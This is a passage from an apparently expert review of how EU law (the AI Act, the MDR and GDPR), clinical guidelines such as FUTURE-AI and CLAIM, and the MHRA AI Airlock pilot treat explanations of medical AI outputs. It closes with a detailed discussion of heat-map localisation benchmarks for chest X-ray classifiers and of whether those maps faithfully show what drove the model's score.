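The AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), places most of its requirements on high-risk systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs assessment by a notified body. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this covers the vast majority of AI devices, including diagnostic imaging software. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. For an X-ray classifier, these are normally the manufacturer and the hospital.

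Article 13(1) requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Article 13(2) requires the system to come with instructions that contain "concise, complete, correct" and clear information. Under Article 13(3), the instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, level of accuracy and known risks, among other things. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's capabilities to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output" and give deployers information that helps them interpret that output. According to the *Article 13* page on the guide site euaiact.com, this text has not changed since its adoption.

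The duty applies only "where applicable", so a provider whose classifier gives only a score has no such capability to describe, and this item does not oblige the provider to add one. If the classifier also draws a heat map, the provider must describe it correctly. The statement "the software displays a Grad-CAM heat map" would be correct whatever drove the score, but "the heat map shows why the software suspects a collapsed lung" would be correct only if the map were faithful.

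Under Article 14, on human oversight, the provider must enable the people who oversee a system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article lists "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account for correct interpretation. A heat map is one of these tools, and the word "correctly" is the strongest basis in the Act for arguing that a heat map must be faithful.

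Article 14 is also the provision that most directly concerns the doctor using the system. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* that the Act contains little about such users. They analysed the Act's effect on a real system under development, which predicts how long each intensive care patient will need to stay so that coordinators can decide who can move to another ward. The hospital is the deployer, but the coordinators have to make sense of the predictions. Hummel and colleagues also note that the Act sets obligations without concrete technical requirements. For instance, the provider has to help users stay aware of automation bias but does not have to show that they rely on the system less.

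Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. For the classifier, accuracy means how well the score identifies collapsed lungs. Article 15 could cover the heat map only if the map counted as an output with its own accuracy. The FDA's draft lifecycle guidance also leaves that argument open.

Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. The provider must describe the system's general logic, its main design choices and the relevance of different parameters. It must also assess the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret outputs, and give the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and "compliance with other relevant requirements" in the same part of the Act, which includes Articles 13 and 14. An assessor could therefore ask which metric shows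 that users can interpret the output correctly. The provider might offer a faithfulness measurement or usability test results, and Annex IV does not specify which is needed.

An assessor who only read the documents could confirm the following:

| Provision | What the documents could confirm | Faithfulness of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The instructions describe the heat map, how to read it and how accurate the device is | Arguably implied, because the instructions must be correct |
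| Article 14 | The provider has planned for oversight, warned about automation bias and checked that users understand the output | Arguably implied, if correct interpretation includes why the model gave the output |
| Article 15 | The provider has measured the accuracy and robustness of the diagnosis and stated the accuracy in the instructions | Absent, unless the explanation counts as an output |
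| Annex IV | The file describes the model's general logic, the interpretation tools and the tests | Absent, except as evidence for Articles 13 and 14 |

### What it means to interpret an output

The disagreement is over what "interpret" means. Suppose the classifier gives an X-ray a score of 0.8. A doctor needs to know what the number means: whether eight in ten such patients have a collapsed lung, what score triggers an alarm, and for which patients the score is unreliable. Instructions and performance data can provide all of this. The doctor may also want to know why this particular X-ray scored 0.8, which only a faithful explanation can show.

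On the stricter reading, interpreting an output correctly includes understanding the reason for it. If the score came from the chest drain but the heat map marks the trapped air, the map will mislead the doctor into taking the score as evidence that the software has detected air. The Act's recitals, which are introductory paragraphs, are not binding but help with interpretation. Recital 72 supports the stricter reading because it states that deployers should be able to understand how a system works.

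In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) read the Act strictly. A legal expert on the team coded the relevant provisions, and the team translated them into technical properties. They concluded that faithfulness and robustness are a "non-negotiable baseline" throughout. To be faithful, an explanation should meet three requirements: include only features that influenced the output, leave out none that did, and cover the model's full rationale. For Articles 13 and 14, they consider it mandatory to leave out no influential feature, but only preferable to include no irrelevant ones. A map that left out a drain that influenced the output would therefore be worse than one that showed the drain and an irrelevant patch of shoulder. For Annex IV, they consider all three requirements mandatory.

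Sovrano and colleagues then scored ten explanation methods against these requirements. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties and weighted mandatory properties more than optional ones. SHAP received 5, 5 and 3 for the three parts of faithfulness. Under Annex IV, where the three count equally, its score was (5 + 5 + 3)/15, or 0.87, the highest of the eligible methods. LIME, which uses a simpler model to approximate the original around a single case, received 2 for each part.

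The scores are of little use for judging a particular device because they rate methods in general and do not show whether a given model's explanations are right. SHAP's top marks assume exact calculations, and Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that common approximations can make it less faithful. The ratings are also judgements based on the literature. ChatGPT drafted them, and the team changed every draft. Grad-CAM was not among the ten because the study covered only methods that work with any type of model. Sovrano and colleagues warn that a good score is not proof of compliance.

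On the more lenient reading, instructions and performance data are enough. The Act does not mention faithfulness, and qualifications such as "where applicable" and "as appropriate and proportionate" would be a strange way to impose it. In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, Panigutti and colleagues (2023) argued that the proposed Act neither required explanation methods nor banned models that nobody can interpret, and relied on documentation and human oversight instead. Hummel and colleagues cite Gyevnar and colleagues (2023), who emphasise that the transparency requirements are broad rather than concrete engineering instructions. A practical argument also supports the lenient reading. If the Act required a faithful explanation of every output, providers would need an accepted way to prove faithfulness, and the existing tests can contradict one another.

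The lenient reading is more convincing for a device that gives only a score, since nothing in Articles 13 to 15 clearly obliges the provider to add an explanation. The stricter reading is more convincing for a device that displays one, because the provider has chosen to give doctors an interpretation tool, and a tool that misreports what drove the output cannot help them interpret it correctly. The stricter reading could discourage providers from offering explanations, since removing a heat map would remove the legal risk it creates. A provider could also keep the map and reduce the risk by describing it vaguely. Courts have not yet applied these articles to medical devices, because the duties have not started.

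### Patients' rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it does not cover most diagnostic devices. The right applies to decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, while medical devices are classified as high-risk through Annex I. If software gives a patient's X-ray a low score and the radiologist then misses a collapsed lung, the patient cannot use Article 86 to find out why.

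There are exceptions, because Annex III includes a few uses in healthcare, including systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. Software that ranks patients as they arrive at an emergency department would fall under Article 86, even if it were also a medical device.

In such a case the patient could ask the hospital for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The hospital might reply that the software had suggested a low priority and that a nurse had agreed because the symptoms were mild. That answer could be true without revealing which inputs drove the software's suggestion. Sovrano and colleagues again read the provision more strictly, and think the explanation must include every feature that influenced the output and nothing else.

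The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. This standard is closer to faithfulness than anything in the AI Act, because a plausible account of some other procedure would not meet it. However, the right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A diagnosis that a doctor makes with the help of software would normally fall outside it, although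 a hospital whose doctors always followed the software's score might struggle to show that a person had made the decision.

### Notified bodies and the tools they use

The MDR has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs diagnostic decisions is currently in class IIa or higher, so it needs a notified body's certificate. For classes IIa and IIb, the notified body examines the technical documentation of only representative devices, so a certificate can cover a device whose documentation the body has not yet examined.

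If an assessor opens the file and doubts a claim about a heat map, the notified body can ask the manufacturer for more evidence or further tests. The AI Act will strengthen these powers by giving notified bodies access to the training and test data and letting them run their own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. When other means of checking have failed, they can also get access to the trained model and its parameters. A notified body could then alter X-rays, run the model again and see whether the heat map had correctly identified what mattered to the model's output, though the Act does not require this test.

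MDCG 2025-6 gives guidance on applying both laws. The MDCG wrote it with the AI Board, the equivalent group of member states for the AI Act. It treats the laws as complementary. A manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation, and a notified body can assess both sets of requirements in one procedure. The guidance is not binding and sets no test of faithfulness. It was published in 2025, before the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for devices.

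Notified bodies have also drawn up questionnaires on AI, first through their German association and later through Team-NB, the European one. These help assessors ask different manufacturers similar questions about data, models and validation. Their effect on explanations depends on which answers an assessor accepts. A manufacturer could write that it uses Grad-CAM to make its model interpretable, without giving any evidence that the heatmaps are right. A more demanding assessor would ask how the manufacturer had tested them.

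European standards could make those demands uniform. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards for the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including prEN 18229-1, a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. Most providers would probably run a faithfulness test if the standard included one. If it asked only for documentation, a provider could benefit from the presumption even with an unfaithful heat map, and an assessor would find it harder to justify an objection.

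### The 2026 omnibus and the MDR revision

Medical devices nearly left the main part of the AI Act in 2026. During negotiations on a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament proposed moving the MDR from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where Articles 13 to 15 do not apply directly. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) supported putting the AI requirements into device law to spare manufacturers overlapping obligations. The campaign group Health Action International opposed the move, arguing in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful high-risk obligations.

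The Council, which represents the member states, wanted both laws to apply, and MedTech Europe conceded that the Council's position had prevailed. The EU published the omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and it entered into force three days later. AI medical devices therefore remain subject to both laws, but their high-risk requirements now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Taylor Wessing explains that the start was delayed because the necessary standards, guidance and assessment infrastructure were not ready.

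The delay will also affect devices already in use. Under the AI Act's transitional rule, a device on the market before the requirements start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Some of the heat maps hospitals use today may therefore never come under Articles 13 and 14.

The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance do not automatically make a product high-risk, provided that their failure poses no risk to health or safety. This change should not exempt the collapsed-lung classifier, even if its manufacturer presents the heat map as user assistance, because the software is itself the medical device and can count as high-risk without being a safety component. A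 heat map can also put a patient at risk if it persuades a doctor to accept a false diagnosis.

The Commission can now limit AI Act requirements where the MDR already imposes equivalent ones. The instructions required by Article 13 overlap considerably with point 23 of the MDR, but the MDR has no close counterpart to Article 14's requirement of correct interpretation. If the Commission nevertheless treated the MDR's usability rules as equivalent, assessors would lose their best legal argument for demanding evidence that explanations are faithful.

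A separate revision of the MDR could change the rules again before 2028. The Commission proposed it on 16 December 2025 to reduce costs, bottlenecks and delays, according to Amand-Eeckhout (2026) of the European Parliament's research service. Taylor Wessing reports that device law would become the primary framework and the AI Act would apply to devices only to a limited extent. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that experts also expected changes to the risk classes for software. Most class I devices need no notified body under the MDR, and a device that needs none is not high-risk under Annex I of the AI Act. If the revision moved some diagnostic software into class I, nobody outside the manufacturer would have to examine the software's explanations before sale.

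The Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, criticised the reduction in independent checks and the exemptions from the AI Act. Its members include notified bodies, which have a commercial interest in those checks, but the criticism is directly relevant to explanations. On 5 December the revision was still a proposal. The full Parliament was due to vote on it later that month, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). If the EU adopts the exemptions before August 2028, Articles 13 and 14 may never apply directly to most diagnostic AI.

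### What the public can see of CE-marked products

Outsiders can rarely find out what a notified body checked. The FDA usually publishes a summary for each device it clears, but the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and class III devices. Much diagnostic software is in class IIa or IIb, so this requirement doesn't cover it.

Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, therefore relied on manufacturers' websites, scientific papers and the EU's device database for information about CE-marked radiology AI. They scored this material against a questionnaire covering how the companies had developed and validated the products, ethical considerations and limits to the products' use. For most products, much of this information was missing. The main gaps concerned training data, ethical considerations and the settings or patients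 for which a product might be unsuitable.

The study measured what companies publish, so a notified body may have seen far more. A hospital can infer from a CE mark on class IIa or IIb software that a notified body has certified the manufacturer, but not that anyone tested the heat map. Any such test would be recorded in the technical documentation or the notified body's assessment report, and the MDR does not entitle the hospital to see either.

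## What clinical and reporting guidelines ask

Manufacturers do not have to follow the guidelines on medical AI that researchers, professional societies and the World Health Organization (WHO) publish. The guidelines still affect what evidence exists about explanations, because researchers and journal reviewers use them to plan and judge studies. Hospitals can also use them when choosing products. The most detailed guideline, FUTURE-AI, recommends that developers test whether explanations are correct, which neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act states explicitly.

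### How experts agreed on FUTURE-AI

Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025) published *FUTURE-AI* in the *BMJ* on behalf of a consortium of 117 experts from 50 countries, including AI scientists, clinicians, ethicists and social scientists. The guideline groups its 30 recommendations under six principles and a general category. Explainability is the sixth principle.

The consortium used a modified Delphi process, in which experts vote and comment in repeated rounds until they largely agree. Six groups of three experts drafted recommendations, one principle per group, and 55 remained after they removed overlaps. A panel of 72 then rated each recommendation on a scale from "absolutely essential" to "not important at all", and the list shrank to 22. It grew to 30 in later rounds. Another 44 experts, who had not taken part earlier, then reviewed the result.

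This process favoured general wording. The consortium dropped recommendations that drew considerable criticism, and these were mainly ones that named specific methods. It would probably also have dropped a rule that developers must run one particular test on every heat map. In an earlier preprint, also called *FUTURE-AI*, Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023) report that many members thought it impractical for third parties to carry out all clinical evaluations, especially where resources are limited. Developers can therefore follow the guideline while evaluating their own products.

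### What FUTURE-AI recommends for explanations

The preprint makes two recommendations on explainability and gives practical steps for each. The first is to establish with users and other experts whether the tool needs explanations. For example, Lekadir and colleagues consider explanations critical for software that makes a diagnosis but unnecessary for software that outlines structures in an image. If the tool needs them, the developer should work out what they are for, which method suits that purpose and what could go wrong, such as users relying too much on the AI.

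This step matters because the purpose determines the test. The developer needs a localisation test if radiologists want the heat map to show where the air is, and a faithfulness test if they want to know what influenced the score.

The second recommendation is to evaluate the explanations, first with computational methods that assess their "correctness" and then with users. The suggested steps cover three of the four claims about an explanation:

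- Expert panels check that the explanations make clinical sense, fit current guidelines and do not point to shortcuts. This mostly tests plausibility.
- Developers calculate measures such as fidelity, consistency, completeness and sensitivity to noise. Fidelity normally means agreement with the model's behaviour, so it is a measure of faithfulness.
- Developers measure how the explanations affect clinicians' confidence and decisions, including whether clinicians become over-reliant. This tests usefulness.

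A further step is to alter the input data and check whether the explanations stay stable, although a wrong explanation can also be stable. The examples do not include localisation.

The panel's check for shortcuts can conflict with the fidelity measure. A heat map that correctly showed the classifier relying on a chest drain would fail the panel's check, although the fault is in the model. If the developer then switched to a method that highlighted the lung, the new map would satisfy the panel and hide the shortcut from doctors. The developer can learn about the model from the panel's verdict only if the map is known to be faithful, which is a good reason to do the computational tests first, as Lekadir and colleagues recommend.

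The guidelines do not specify a measure of faithfulness or set a passing score. Accepted faithfulness tests can disagree, so developers can report whichever one makes their product look best.

The consortium also gave this recommendation a low priority. It rated each recommendation as "recommended" or "highly recommended", separately for research prototypes and for tools meant for clinical use. For clinical tools, 26 of the 30 were highly recommended, but evaluating explanations was not. Deciding whether users need explanations was highly recommended for both prototypes and clinical tools. A developer who followed only the highly recommended items could agree with radiologists that a heat map was needed and build one without ever testing it.

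FUTURE-AI has nevertheless had some influence beyond research. Salih and colleagues took their criteria from it to audit the FDA's public summaries. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes FUTURE-AI as an excellent source for extending health technology assessment, which helps health systems decide whether a product is worth buying. A hospital could go further and write a fidelity test into its purchase contract, which would bind that supplier to the test.

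### The World Health Organization's guidance

The WHO's 2021 guidance is more general. It includes transparency and explainability in its six ethical principles for health AI, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers. Lekadir and colleagues note that the WHO's report on ethical and legal challenges was meant for health ministries and government agencies and did not explore technical and clinical aspects. A ministry could cite the principle when asking a manufacturer for explanations, but would have to decide for itself which of the four claims to test.

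In 2024 the WHO added more than 40 recommendations on large multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. It warned that these models can encourage automation bias among health professionals. This matters when judging whether explanations are useful, because even a faithful explanation does harm if it makes doctors more likely to accept wrong outputs.

### CLAIM and other reporting checklists

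Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose in a published study. Imaging journals most often recommend the *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, though they rarely make any AI guideline compulsory. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) led CLAIM's latest update, working with a panel of physicians, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians.

Under item 31 of the 44, authors who use an explanation method should describe it, give its settings, and "describe how these methods were validated in the current study". For a study on collapsed lungs, citing the paper that introduced Grad-CAM would not be enough, because that paper did not test the method on the study's model.

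However, the item does not define "validated", so authors could answer it with a test of localisation, plausibility or usefulness and never test faithfulness. Elsewhere in the document, Tejani and colleagues discourage the word "validation" as ambiguous and suggest "internal testing" and "external testing" instead, but they offer no alternative to "validated" for explanations.

The request for validation is also easy to miss because it appears in the accompanying text and not in the checklist, where the line reads only "Methods for explainability or interpretability". An author working from the checklist could tick "Yes" and give the number of the page that mentions Grad-CAM without having validated it.

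Many papers do not do even that much. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak, Köse and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of reviews that had checked 421 imaging studies against the 2020 version of the checklist, which had a similar item on explanation methods and how they were validated. Fewer than half of the studies to which the item applied complied with it, whereas the median study complied with 68% of all applicable items.

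The share of studies that validated their explanations is probably lower than the reported figure. Koçak and colleagues counted partly reported items as reported, so a paper that named its heat map method but never tested it could pass. The reported figure could also be too low, because reviews differed in whether they allowed for items that did not apply, and some may have failed studies that had no explanation to validate. More than half of the studies (222) came from a single neuroradiology review, so the result may not hold for chest X-rays.

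There is also no sign that the checklist has improved reporting on explanations. Such reporting became more common from 1997 to 2024, but its correlation with publication year was practically zero (−0.002) among studies published after CLAIM came out in 2020. A smaller appraisal in *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of AI that detects disease around dental implants, found that only one study reported an explanation method.

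Other checklists include the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which has 27 items for studies that develop or evaluate prediction models, and STARD-AI (2025), which is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Lekadir and colleagues suggest using TRIPOD+AI when publishing the results of tests on explanations. But these checklists govern how researchers report a study, and complete reporting does not make up for missing tests.

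### The AI Airlock pilot

The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has examined explanations on a real product. Its AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox in which manufacturers and regulators work together to find where existing rules do not fit AI devices. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers a pilot that ended in March 2025. The MHRA accepted five of 40 applicants, and four completed the pilot.

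Explainability came up for one product, OncoFlow, which helps teams of cancer specialists decide on treatment. One part extracts facts such as tumour size from written radiology and pathology reports, and the other matches the patient to treatment guidelines. OncoFlow does not read images, but its users face the same problem of judging whether a displayed reason is the real one.

The OncoFlow team used 12,000 reports on breast cancer patients from Barts Health NHS Trust. The team expected simple rule-based software to be easier to explain and large language models to perform better. The rule-based software did poorly at both tasks, while the final language-model version extracted clinical data with up to 90% accuracy. The team therefore had to find ways to explain the more opaque system.

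The team tried SHAP, a variant called SHAP-IQ, and LIME to estimate which parts of the clinical text had influenced the output. SHAP and SHAP-IQ ranked distant metastasis (cancer that has spread to other parts of the body) and HER2 status (a tumour marker that affects treatment) as the most influential features. A "reasoning" feature made the model describe the steps behind its answer. For treatment suggestions, the software retrieved relevant guideline passages and based its answer on them. With the MHRA's help, the team also wrote a plain-language statement of how the product worked and what its risks were.

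Clinicians reviewed the outputs to judge whether they were meaningful and trustworthy, and 16 of them answered a survey. Three-quarters said that understanding the AI's reasoning was extremely important, and 94% valued knowing how the model weighted clinical features. The MHRA took the second result as confirming that tools like SHAP and LIME are relevant.

The survey shows that clinicians want this information, but it cannot show whether SHAP or LIME gave them the right weights. In its hypothesis, the team proposed to verify explainability by checking that the system's justifications were clear, comprehensible and consistent, but a made-up justification can also meet those criteria. The case study describes no test of faithfulness, such as changing the HER2 result in a report and checking whether the output changed as SHAP predicted. The guideline passages are more dependable because a clinician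 can compare the recommendation with them, whether or not they led to the model's answer.

Some of these doubts came up at a workshop the MHRA held in March 2025. According to its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, participants pointed out that SHAP and LIME rely on models that themselves need explaining. They suggested comparing the results of different methods, and checking explanations against what clinicians find plausible from experience. Agreement between methods would be reassuring, but two methods can share a flaw, and the check against clinical experience tests only plausibility.

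The MHRA concluded that the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 do not address explainability and that current guidance under-specifies it. One standard it reviewed, BS/AAMI 34971, defines explainability as presenting the important factors that influence a decision in a way humans can understand, so an explanation that listed factors with no influence would not meet the definition. But the MHRA found no clear criteria for choosing metrics, and noted that regulators already accept many devices that are not fully explainable, some in high-risk settings.

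The MHRA recommended guidance that would encourage developers to suit explanations to the clinical question, the risk and the time available. Where appropriate, a model should also communicate what informed a decision and what it excluded. The MHRA suggested that developers could do this through model reasoning or model cards, but it did not recommend a way to check that the stated reasons were the real ones.

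The pilot's conclusions carry limited weight because the MHRA did not review the manufacturers' technical files or have access to the test data, and it states that the report is not formal guidance. The MHRA has since completed a second phase with seven AI technologies, which ran until March 2026, according to its *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

### The requests compared

The table shows what FUTURE-AI, the WHO's 2021 principle, CLAIM and the Airlock pilot ask for. FUTURE-AI comes closest to requiring evidence of faithfulness, but a developer can still choose the test and decide what counts as passing.

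| Document | Explanation requested | Validation requested | Faithfulness named | Test specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUTURE-AI | Yes, if users need one | Yes, at the lower of two priority levels | Yes, as "correctness" and "fidelity" | No, only examples of measures |
| WHO principle (2021) | Yes, in general terms | No | No | No |
| CLAIM (2024) | No, but authors should describe any they use | Yes, in the text but not in the checklist line | No | No |
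| AI Airlock pilot | Yes, suited to the user and the risk | Only as a workshop suggestion to test with users | No, though users should learn what informed a decision | No |

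## Localisation tests: does the heat map cover the lesion?

The FDA's draft guidance calls for "appropriate testing" of explanations and CLAIM calls for authors to validate them, but neither specifies a test. Developers can easily offer a localisation test, which compares the heat map with experts' outline of the abnormality. Once radiologists have outlined the abnormalities in a set of X-rays, developers can score any number of maps against those outlines.

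### How the scoring works

A heat map gives every pixel a value, while an outline only separates the lesion from the rest of the image. To compare them, the tester chooses a threshold and keeps the pixels above it. A common score is then intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that the map and the lesion share divided by the number that belong to either:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

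Here $M$ is the set of pixels kept from the map and $L$ is the set inside the outline. Suppose 100 pixels are kept from the map of a collapsed lung, the radiologist has outlined 80 pixels of trapped air, and 60 pixels are in both. The union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0.

The score depends on the threshold as well as the map. With other thresholds, the same map might give these results:

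| Threshold | Pixels kept | Shared with the lesion | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 240 | 80 | 240 | 0.33 |
| Middle | 100 | 60 | 120 | 0.50 |
| High | 30 | 30 | 80 | 0.38 |

At the low threshold, the map covers all the air and a lot of healthy lung. At the high threshold, it marks only air but misses most of it. If the pass mark were 0.5, the developer could decide whether the map passed by choosing the threshold.

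Qiu measured this effect on 984 boxes that radiologists had drawn on chest X-rays. The software drew its own box around the brightest part of each class activation map. With the threshold at 50% of the map's range, the typical box was almost six times as large as the radiologist's. A box that large cannot reach an IoU above 0.17. Raising the threshold to 70% shrank the boxes. The share with an IoU of at least 0.1 rose from 53% to 59%, but the share reaching 0.5 fell from 14% to 7%. The better threshold depends on the pass mark, so an overlap score means little unless the developer states both.

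Hit rate does not require a threshold. The tester finds the highest point of the map and counts a hit if that point lies inside the outline. The hit rate is the share of lesions with a hit, regardless of the map's size or shape. The map for one X-ray showing fluid around the lung had an IoU of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit because its highest point lay inside the outline.

### The radiologist benchmark

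That X-ray comes from *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), the reference study of its time. The study set the first human benchmark for the task by giving radiologists the same test as the software. The figures here are from the July 2022 version, and some changed slightly when *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study that October.

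Saporta and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM build a map from a network's feature maps. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation trace the network's score back to individual pixels. Occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the score changes.

They tested the methods on ten findings: collapsed lung, airless lung tissue (atelectasis), consolidation, fluid in the lungs (oedema), fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), lung opacity, lung lesions, an enlarged heart, a widened central chest, and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined each finding on the same images and marked its most representative point, and comparing their work with the reference outlines gave the human scores.

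Grad-CAM on a network called DenseNet-121 generally did best, so Saporta and colleagues compared that combination with the radiologists:

| | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of the heat map | 26.6% worse than radiologists | 29.4% worse |
| Findings where the map was significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Findings where the map was significantly better | 2 of 10 | None |
| Largest gap (lung lesions) | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |

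The averages are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 18% to 35% for IoU and 15% to 43% for hit rate. The gap was largest for abnormalities that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places on one X-ray. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably contributes, since a nodule can be smaller than one grid cell. These are also some of the abnormalities for which an accurate heat map would help patients most, because doctors can easily overlook them.

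The heat map had a higher IoU than the radiologists on atelectasis and consolidation, by 56% for consolidation, but it did not necessarily find those abnormalities better. Qiu reanalysed the outlines and found that the benchmark radiologists' typically covered only about two-thirds of the area of the reference outlines. A careful reader who draws tightly gets a lower IoU when the reference outline is loose. On hit rate, which ignores size, the map was not significantly better for any finding.

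The comparison was slightly uneven because the radiologists knew which findings were present, while the software had to detect them. Saporta and colleagues allowed for this by scoring the map only where the network had correctly detected the finding. They also repeated the IoU test with a threshold tuned for the best overlap and got similar results, so a poor choice of threshold does not explain the gap.

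The network recognised support devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the heat map's peak fell on the device only 36% of the time. Support devices were thus an exception to the idea that a model that detects something well will also show where it is. Heat maps may therefore miss the drain shortcut, even when the network is very good at detecting tubes.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models' heat maps still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai and colleagues used Saporta's outlines, released as CheXlocalize, to test two classifiers they had trained at another hospital. The Grad-CAM peak fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The figure for radiologists was 88.8%. Accuracy varied widely between findings. The convolutional network's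 map located 96% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital but only 5% of cases of thickened lung lining in Vietnam. The transformer's map never located a collapsed lung at the training hospital.

An enlarged heart is easy to locate because it is large and always in roughly the same place. To find out how much of a heat map's score comes from this kind of luck, Qiu took the box from each map, moved it elsewhere without changing its size, and scored it again. On seven findings that a fixed box could not locate, the two standard maps clearly beat their displaced copies on only two to four, depending on the map, the network and the overlap measure. On the CheXlocalize images, Grad-CAM's average score on one measure was slightly below that of its displaced boxes. Radiologists' boxes beat their own displaced copies on four to seven of seven or eight findings, so it is possible to pass the test.

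Foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and adapt to many tasks, often do worse. *XBench* (2025) compared seven models that link images to text. CLIP, a general model, had an average hit rate of 7.4%, and its biomedical counterpart BioMedCLIP had 9.1%. Their hit rates for collapsed lungs were 4.1% and 2.0%. Models trained to match words with particular image regions did better, and the models that classified best also tended to localise best.

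*Attention Without Grounding* covers models that answer questions in text. Their heat maps often show attention, the weight a model gives each part of the image as it writes. In MedGemma, Google's medical model, less of the attention fell inside the radiologist's box (3.7%) than inside the same kind of box moved to one side (4.2%) or far away (5.2%). On CheXlocalize, the best method for drawing MedGemma's maps reached a hit rate of up to 51%, but no method put more than 22% of a map's total weight inside the outline, so a map can peak on the lesion while most of its weight lies elsewhere.

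*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) presents examples in which existing methods mark most of the image or the wrong part of it, while a new method, MedFocus, marks smaller areas closer to the experts' boxes. The paper describes this as a difference in how well the methods locate the evidence behind the models' predictions. A closer match to an expert's box supports that description only if the model actually used the area inside the box.

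### From overlap to faithfulness

Saporta and colleagues pointed out that poor localisation could be the fault of the model or of the method that drew the heat map. If a map misses the trapped air, the model may have used something else, which the map correctly shows, or the model may have used the air and the map may be wrong. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* was less careful. It explained that heat maps highlight the areas that influenced a model and described Saporta's study as measuring their validity, which treats localisation as a test of the explanation itself.

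Good localisation is just as ambiguous, as chest drains show. Doctors place the drain in the space where air has collected around the lung, so a radiologist's outline of the air can easily contain part of the tube. If a classifier bases its score on the drain and the heat map correctly peaks there, the test may record a hit. In the data that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. A classifier that recognised only drains could in principle score a hit on all of those cases, and its 80% hit rate would look like strong evidence that it had learned to recognise collapsed lungs.

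The inference is easier to check with ten invented cases because, unlike in a real test, the cause of every score is known. All ten patients have a collapsed lung, and the classifier correctly flags each one.

| Cases | What drove the score | Where the map peaks | Hit | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Trapped air | Trapped air | Yes | Yes |
| 4–6 | A drain inside the outlined air | The drain | Yes | Yes |
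| 7 | The "R" marker in the corner | Trapped air | Yes | No |
| 8–9 | The "R" marker in the corner | The "R" marker | No | Yes |
| 10 | Trapped air | The shoulder | No | No |

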